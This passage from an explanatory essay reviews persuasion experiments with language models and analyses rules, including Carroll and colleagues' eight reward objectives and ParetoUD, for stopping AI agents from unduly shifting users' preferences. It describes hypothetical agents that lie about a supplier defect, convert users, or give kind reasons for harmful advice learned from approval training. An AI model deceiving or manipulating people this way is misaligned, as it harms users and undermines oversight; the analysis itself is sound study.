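The number of claims also matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The effects below are percentage points of agreement beyond a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

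Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to give many facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies based on moral values, or on drawing people out about their own experience, did worse than only telling the model to be persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a similar result from experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI agents persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence.

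The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either. A model that produces many claims quickly probably makes more mistakes, while the persuasion comes from the number of claims.

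This is good for honest agents, because Grace's agent shouldn't need to lie to be convincing. But it also means an honesty rule may leave most of an agent's persuasive power in place. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasive chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. The study tested one model at one time, so it can't establish a trend, but it shows that a chatbot can be persuasive when nearly all of its individual claims are accurate.

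The conspiracy experiments and the political ones seem to give different results for how much persuasive power an agent loses by being truthful, possibly because of their topics. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so a chatbot limited to true statements had little to say for them. On questions such as housing or tax, an agent can support either side with plenty of true facts. If this explanation is right, honesty rules protect people best when the facts nearly settle a question and least when people are choosing between values.

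People also can't be relied on to enforce the rule. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much people felt lied to. People's sense of having learned a lot was just as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across thirteen groups of AI and human persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

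Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them might make them more careful, but it can also weaken arguments that rest on largely true claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that such a warning reduced persuasion by a chatbot that was mostly accurate. If Grace's agent began by saying it wanted her to drop supplier A, she might discount a test report that she ought to believe.

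### Asking permission first

An agent could leave the decision to the overseer by asking before it influences them. Grace's agent might say, "I have information that may change your view of supplier A. Would you like to hear it?" She would probably say yes. Henry would also say yes, and his agent would then tell him about the invented defect, so asking permission doesn't ensure that what the agent says is true.

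The more specific the agent's question is, the more it reveals. If the agent asks the overseer, "May I tell you that A's parts often fail?", it has already told her. So the agent can ask either a vague question that reveals little or a precise one that has the effect it was asking permission for.

People could give permission in advance for whole categories of influence, for example by allowing education and forbidding manipulation. But people classify the same act differently. Suppose someone asks an agent to help them live a long life. The agent works out that members of a church have friends who look after them when they are ill, so it teaches the user about a religion until they convert. The company's reviewers, whose approval trains the agent, count religious instruction as education, but the user would have called it manipulation before the lessons began.

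The agent in this case needn't have deceived anyone. It was trying to do what the user asked, and it may have been right about the benefits of joining a church. The reviewers made the mistake, or perhaps the user was too suspicious of religious teaching. Either way, the agent followed the rule as its overseers understood it, and the user is now religious and unlikely to complain.

Instead of relying on the reviewers, the agent could ask the user directly: "I think you would live longer if you joined a church. I'd like to teach you about one, and I expect that you would come to believe in it." This is an improvement, and many people would refuse. Asking works here because the effect on the user is large and easy to name, unlike most influence. An agent that plans someone's meals, news and appointments affects their tastes in thousands of small ways, and it can't ask about every one.

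One proposal for small effects is that an agent should describe the benefits and harms it expects as well as it can, then give almost no weight to any effect it thought too trivial to mention. Under this rule, Henry's agent could not choose its wording to tilt him towards B unless it had told him about that effect. This would remove many hidden motives. But Grace's agent might disclose every effect it expected and still be mistaken about the parts, and she would have agreed to be misinformed.

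The rule also depends on checking the agent's actual motives. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' approval, and those chatbots gave kind reasons for harmful advice. An agent's own account of its motives would therefore be weak evidence that it had followed the rule.

### Penalising only unusual influence

Perhaps the rule should allow ordinary influence and penalise only influence that is out of proportion to the request. Someone who asks for a comparison of two suppliers expects it to change their views a little. A designer could look at the usual range of effects for such a request and penalise the agent for going beyond it.

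Suppose an ordinary supplier report changes a manager's values by up to 20 points, and an agent's report may not change them by more than that. Grace values A at 100, and her agent wants to tell her that it is worth 20, a change of 80. To stay within the limit, the agent would have to describe A as worth 80, and she would still prefer A to B. Under this rule, the agent would have to play down the defect because it is serious. Most reports change little because most suppliers are roughly as good as their customers think. When one is much worse, an honest report has an unusually large effect.

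The designer could instead base the limit on how much an honest report would normally change the views of a manager whose supplier had this defect. The limits would then correctly be 80 for Grace and 0 for Henry. But to set them, the designer would have to know whether the parts fail, which is what the rule was supposed to help the manager find out.

A request to be taught philosophy raises a different problem, because no fact about the parts could set the limit. The student is asking for something that often changes what people think and sometimes how they live. A course that leaves all their views untouched may have failed, but if they finish it agreeing with the teacher about everything, the teacher may have indoctrinated them.

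Suppose students on a typical course change their minds about three questions out of twenty. An agent could keep to this average and still choose which three, perhaps those on which its developer would like people to agree. An honest teacher might lead a student to change their mind about nine questions because the student had never thought about them. A limit on the number of changes would penalise the honest teacher but not the agent.

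Supporters of a limit accept that the amount of influence can't be the only test, and would also ask whether the agent influenced the person in a way that was normal for the task. For example, a propagandist might pay agents to give their users certain opinions. An agent asked to teach philosophy could promote one of those opinions, stay within the limit and spend the payment on better lessons. This would be an abnormal way to teach, even if the student's views moved no further than usual. But judging whether teaching is normal means judging the process, so the designer would again need criteria for legitimate influence.

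It is also unclear what is normal for an AI system. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people tested. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. An ordinary AI conversation therefore goes beyond a limit based on human persuaders, while a limit based on AI systems will rise as they become more persuasive.

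Those experiments also tested a limit that would be easy to apply, holding an AI system to roughly human length and speed. The AI systems normally wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under the limit, the AI system lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

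A limit like this would slow down Henry's agent without anyone having to decide what is true, but it would slow down Grace's agent too. People who talked to the restricted system rated their learning roughly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. That hardly matters for a one-sentence warning about faulty parts, but it would be a serious loss for a philosophy course.

The effect of a single conversation with the AI systems also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. One might conclude that occasional conversations need no limit, and that designers should worry mainly about assistants people use every day.

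But a short-lived change can be enough if the person acts on it at once. In another of the experiments, people talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser and could then donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised almost 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity kept the original donations. If Henry signs a two-year contract with B on the day his agent lies to him, the contract will still bind him after he has forgotten why he gave up on A.

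## Can one rule satisfy the overseer both before and after?

Designers who can't tell good influence from bad end up limiting both. They could avoid this by requiring that the overseer approve of the influence from every point of view, before and after, rather than judging it themselves. Converting Bob would fail this test because he objects before the conversion. Tutoring would pass if the pupil wanted the lessons at the start and was glad of them at the end.

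Only one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare works like this. The table sets out all eight.

| Rule | Whose view scores each step | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Leaves Derek alone | Converts Bob over three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Gives the news reader ordinary news | Converts Bob even over one step |
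| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves the unconverted Bob alone | Keeps a converted Bob converted, pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the agent | Lets a converted Bob recover | Pushes Derek into poetry, never improves on what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the agent may not alter how they change | Protects Bob, Derek and the news reader | Rules out teaching and therapy |
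| Myopic reward | The person at that step, ignoring later steps | Gives no credit for a slow campaign | Serves clickbait, keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Works if they choose well | They have to choose, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the agent could bring about, each with a veto | Leaves no version worse off than inaction would | Often allows only inaction |

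Carroll and colleagues also work out the best policy under each rule for Bob, Derek, the news reader, Diana and Charlie. They grade the results, but warn that the grades are a matter of judgement. Constrained real-time reward is the only rule they grade as acceptable, or nearly so, in all five cases. But a switched-off system would get the same grades, because under this rule the agent never does more than the default. Most of these examples involve influence that people would want to avoid, so they make caution seem to have few drawbacks. Examples about tutors would probably favour a different rule.

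*Privileged reward* scores every step with one reward function, R_θ*, that the designers consider correct. The chosen state θ* might be Alice on a calm day, or an ideal Alice who has never existed. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if, among other things, they knew more and thought faster. Other methods try to infer someone's real preferences from behaviour that includes lapses, such as eating a doughnut after resolving not to. These methods privilege the self who made the resolution.

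Carroll and colleagues don't object to this rule if the chosen function leads to good behaviour. But choosing that function is the problem the designers started with, and a choice that looks reasonable can backfire. If the designers privilege the ambitious Derek, the assistant will push him into a life he hates.

Developers may also create a privileged judge by accident. A reward model that learns from many people in many moods blends their judgements into one fixed way of scoring. Carroll and colleagues point out that this blend may not match any state a real person could be in. They think it is unlikely to balance earlier and later selves correctly unless someone designs it to.

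### A veto for every version of the person

Choosing actions by a person's total satisfaction can overrule a preference they hold in every mood. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which one action puts a person into a state where they rate everything more highly. Suppose that action is a pep talk, which makes the person elated at the next step, while a quiet step returns them to their ordinary mood. In an ordinary mood, they score a step with a pep talk 0 and a quiet step 5. In an elated mood, the scores are 20 and 25.

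Over five steps, staying quiet earns 25 in real-time reward. Giving four pep talks and then staying quiet earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, so the agent gives the pep talks. But the person prefers quiet in both moods. The ordinary self scores the pep-talk plan 5 and the quiet plan 25, and the elated self scores them 105 and 125.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that respects this kind of agreement. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total score of policy π when the person in state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

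EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person that the agent could bring about must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the rule then picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule *ParetoUD*. Each self compares only its own scores, so the rule doesn't need to put different selves on the same scale.

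Diana's case shows that the rule is strict but can still allow some help. As before, the tired Diana scores a nudge −100 and being left alone +10, while the energised Diana scores them +100 and −100. Now suppose the trainer can also mention the good weather, which the tired Diana scores +11 and the energised Diana −50, or suggest a short walk, which they score +12 and +20 respectively.

| Policy over five steps | Tired Diana | Energised Diana | Passes? |
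|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | −500 | Yes |
| Nudge once, then do nothing | −60 | −300 | No |
| Nudge every time | −500 | 500 | No |
| Mention the weather every time | 55 | −250 | Yes |
| Suggest a walk every time | 60 | 100 | Yes |

If the trainer can only nudge or do nothing, only inaction passes, because each nudge leaves the tired Diana 110 points worse off than leaving her alone. If it also has the two gentler options, some help passes, and ParetoUD chooses the walk because both selves prefer it to mentioning the weather. How cautious the rule is therefore depends partly on how many options the designers give the agent.

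Every version of the overseer that the agent could bring about has the veto, including versions it could create only by behaving badly. Suppose a system could teach Bob to check sources. The unconverted Bob scores the lesson +30. The converted Bob scores it −150 and doing nothing −100, so he blocks the lesson even if he never comes to exist. Grace's agent has a similar problem, because the Grace who still believes supplier A is sound would veto the warning.

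The rule can also be too lenient. It compares whole policies, so an agent can make up for a harmful step with several useful ones. Suppose Bob's feed can also show football results, which the unconverted Bob scores +40 and the converted Bob 0. Showing football five times scores 200 for the unconverted Bob and 0 for the converted one. Replacing one of the five with a conspiracy theory scores 160 − 100 = 60 and 100. Inaction scores 50 and −500, so both policies pass. Both are also efficient, because each Bob prefers a different one. The rule therefore allows one conspiracy theory in five. Real assistants are often very useful, so they would have plenty of room to offset harmful steps.

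ParetoUD also lets the assistant frighten Charlie about dehydration so that he drinks more water. Every possible version of Charlie scores the result at least as highly as being left alone, and the scores don't penalize the scare tactic itself. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

### Counterexamples and what they prove

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and they suggest that there may be no straightforward solution. They show that each rule fails in at least one small example, and they describe the examples as proofs that such failures exist. This result is weaker than an impossibility theorem, which covers every possible rule of a certain kind. Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no method of combining ranked votes can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

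The arithmetic does prove the narrower point that if a system can only show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, every policy except inaction leaves one version of Bob worse off than inaction would. The matching cases of Bob and Diana count against a wider range of rules, but someone who would leave both of them alone could reject that argument.

All eight rules add up scores over time, so the comparison doesn't cover a rule that, for example, forbids any single step a person strongly objects to. Such a rule would stop the football feed from including a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly how people score everything and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, and it does show that better data alone wouldn't settle whose view should count. But the examples don't show how often real people's earlier and later selves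 disagree this sharply, and Carroll and colleagues call for work with real human data.

### What philosophers would tell the designer

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people choosing for themselves. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. An assistant trained on her old wishes would steer her to the band.

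Derek Parfit raised a similar question in 1984 about someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed their mind. The old wish alone hardly seems to give this person a reason to write poems now. Under what Parfit called the *present-aim theory*, people should act on what they want at the time, without giving special weight to what they will want later. A designer who followed this theory would discard Blandine's old record and help her apply for physics. Carroll and colleagues compare the theory to initial reward, possibly with a new record at every step. The main objection to applying it to an AI agent is that the agent may have caused the present wish.

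The past may still matter. Pettigrew asks whether we owe our past selves some consideration when we benefit from their sacrifices. If we do, and Alice has kept to a hard diet for two years, her assistant should hesitate before helping her undo the results in a week.

Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and police work, shows what Krister Bykvist's advice to consult our possible future selves might mean for an assistant. Aneri slightly prefers conformity to making her own decisions, so conservation work would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose she would give conservation work a score of 7 if she took it, and police work an 8 after it had changed her. A designer who compared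 these scores would recommend the police.

But an agent that compared contented future selves could favour whichever life made its user easiest to please.

Pettigrew would have people combine his weighted average of their selves' values with their current beliefs about the world. If the present Aneri scores police work 4, and we leave out her past values, then giving her present values weight w and her future values the rest scores police work at 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w. Conservation work scores 7, so she should choose it if her present values have more than a quarter of the weight. A designer could follow the same procedure, but somebody has to set the weights, and the answer depends on them.

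Carroll and colleagues add that reconsidering the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, wants to sign a binding agreement to give part of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew relates the case to Parfit's Russian nobleman. Suppose the younger and older Fernando each score their own preferred option 10 points above the other, and whichever of them is deciding gives his present self 60% of the weight. The younger Fernando signs, because signing comes out 2 points ahead (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2). At retirement, the same calculation favours the children by 2 points. An assistant that repeated the calculation would sign him up and later try to cancel. Fixing the weights at the start would prevent this, but it would again give the earlier self the final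 say.

The weights might at least distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, since Diana could give most of the weight to her energised self and Bob could give none to his converted self. Carroll and colleagues wonder whether this would count the same preference twice, because Bob's low scores for conspiracy theories may already reflect how little he wants to become a happy conspiracy theorist.

### Better off by whose judgement?

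Governments have a similar problem when they *nudge* people, which means presenting options in a way that steers a choice without removing any of them. Putting healthier dishes at the top of a menu is a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed accepting a nudge if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) acknowledges that this test is somewhat ambiguous, and he separates cases in which people already have clear preferences from those in which they struggle with self-control.

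In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) explains that the test is whether the person after the nudge would assent to it if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. This protects people from lies better than an ordinary rating does, but the tester has to decide what counts as irrational. Suppose a nudge leads someone to raise their monthly pension payment from £140 to £200. If they care much less about their old age than about today, they might reject the nudge, but they might accept it if the tester treats that attitude as irrational and removes it.

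Pettigrew also argues that we should ask people whether they are glad they were nudged, not only whether they are glad of the choice they made. Some people would rather make their own mistakes. An assistant's designer could ask Alice the same question about her diet.

The main objection concerns choices that change what people value. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. The new parent loves the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, although it seems wrong. Laurie Paul and Sunstein had already raised this concern in 2019.

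An obvious repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. The childless person would refuse, so the nudge would not pass. Pettigrew calls this repair a natural adjustment but says it still has a problem. Carroll and colleagues describe his eventual proposal as also requiring approval at both times, but with people judging each time by their *global* values, which give some weight to what they value at other times. Because she cares about her energised self, the tired Diana could agree to a nudge she dislikes. Carroll and colleagues regard unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test to agents that act many times.

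Requiring approval both before and after doesn't determine which choice an AI system should encourage when a person would be happy with either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would be glad to have either career after choosing it, and thinks that remaining stuck is worst both before and after the choice. ParetoUD therefore lets the system choose arbitrarily which career to encourage. If the system's owner sells cookery courses, the rule won't stop the system from always encouraging cooking. The system could describe both careers and let Taylor choose, but someone would have to build in that option.

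In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that their test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices like this. They suggest a measure of welfare might settle some of them, though there are serious questions about whether we can compare such different lives on a single scale.

In other cases, people would regret any choice. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Under ParetoUD, a writing assistant would do nothing, because the Cheragh with higher standards would veto the novel. Inaction passes only because the rule compares it with itself, and Cheragh would still regret it.

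### Acceptable help without a best rule

Later work has tried to avoid having to choose between unwanted influence and inaction. *Constructive Alignment*, for instance, proposes governing how preferences change instead of satisfying fixed ones, within limits that someone still has to set.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a different reason. People help friends, pupils and patients in ways that most of us find acceptable, without any theory of which self should count, and they suggest that AI assistants could do the same. Similarly, countries hold elections to combine many people's preferences despite proofs that no voting method is perfect.

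A designer therefore needs a system that avoids clear wrongs and helps where most people would agree that it helped, not one that scores highest under a rule that works for Bob, Diana and everyone else. The designer could use the veto as a default and require a person to approve any exceptions. That person might let a tutoring system change how pupils feel about mathematics, but would not let a shopping assistant change how customers feel about debt. If every useful action fails the veto, Carroll and colleagues think this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

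The main difficulty is that human helpers face limits that an AI system may not. A friend who gives Alice bad advice about food influences one person, and her other friends can dispute it. An assistant can repeat the same mistake with millions of users. Training also selects for whatever scores well, so if the standard for acceptable help is vague, an agent may learn to go as far as its reviewers will let it.
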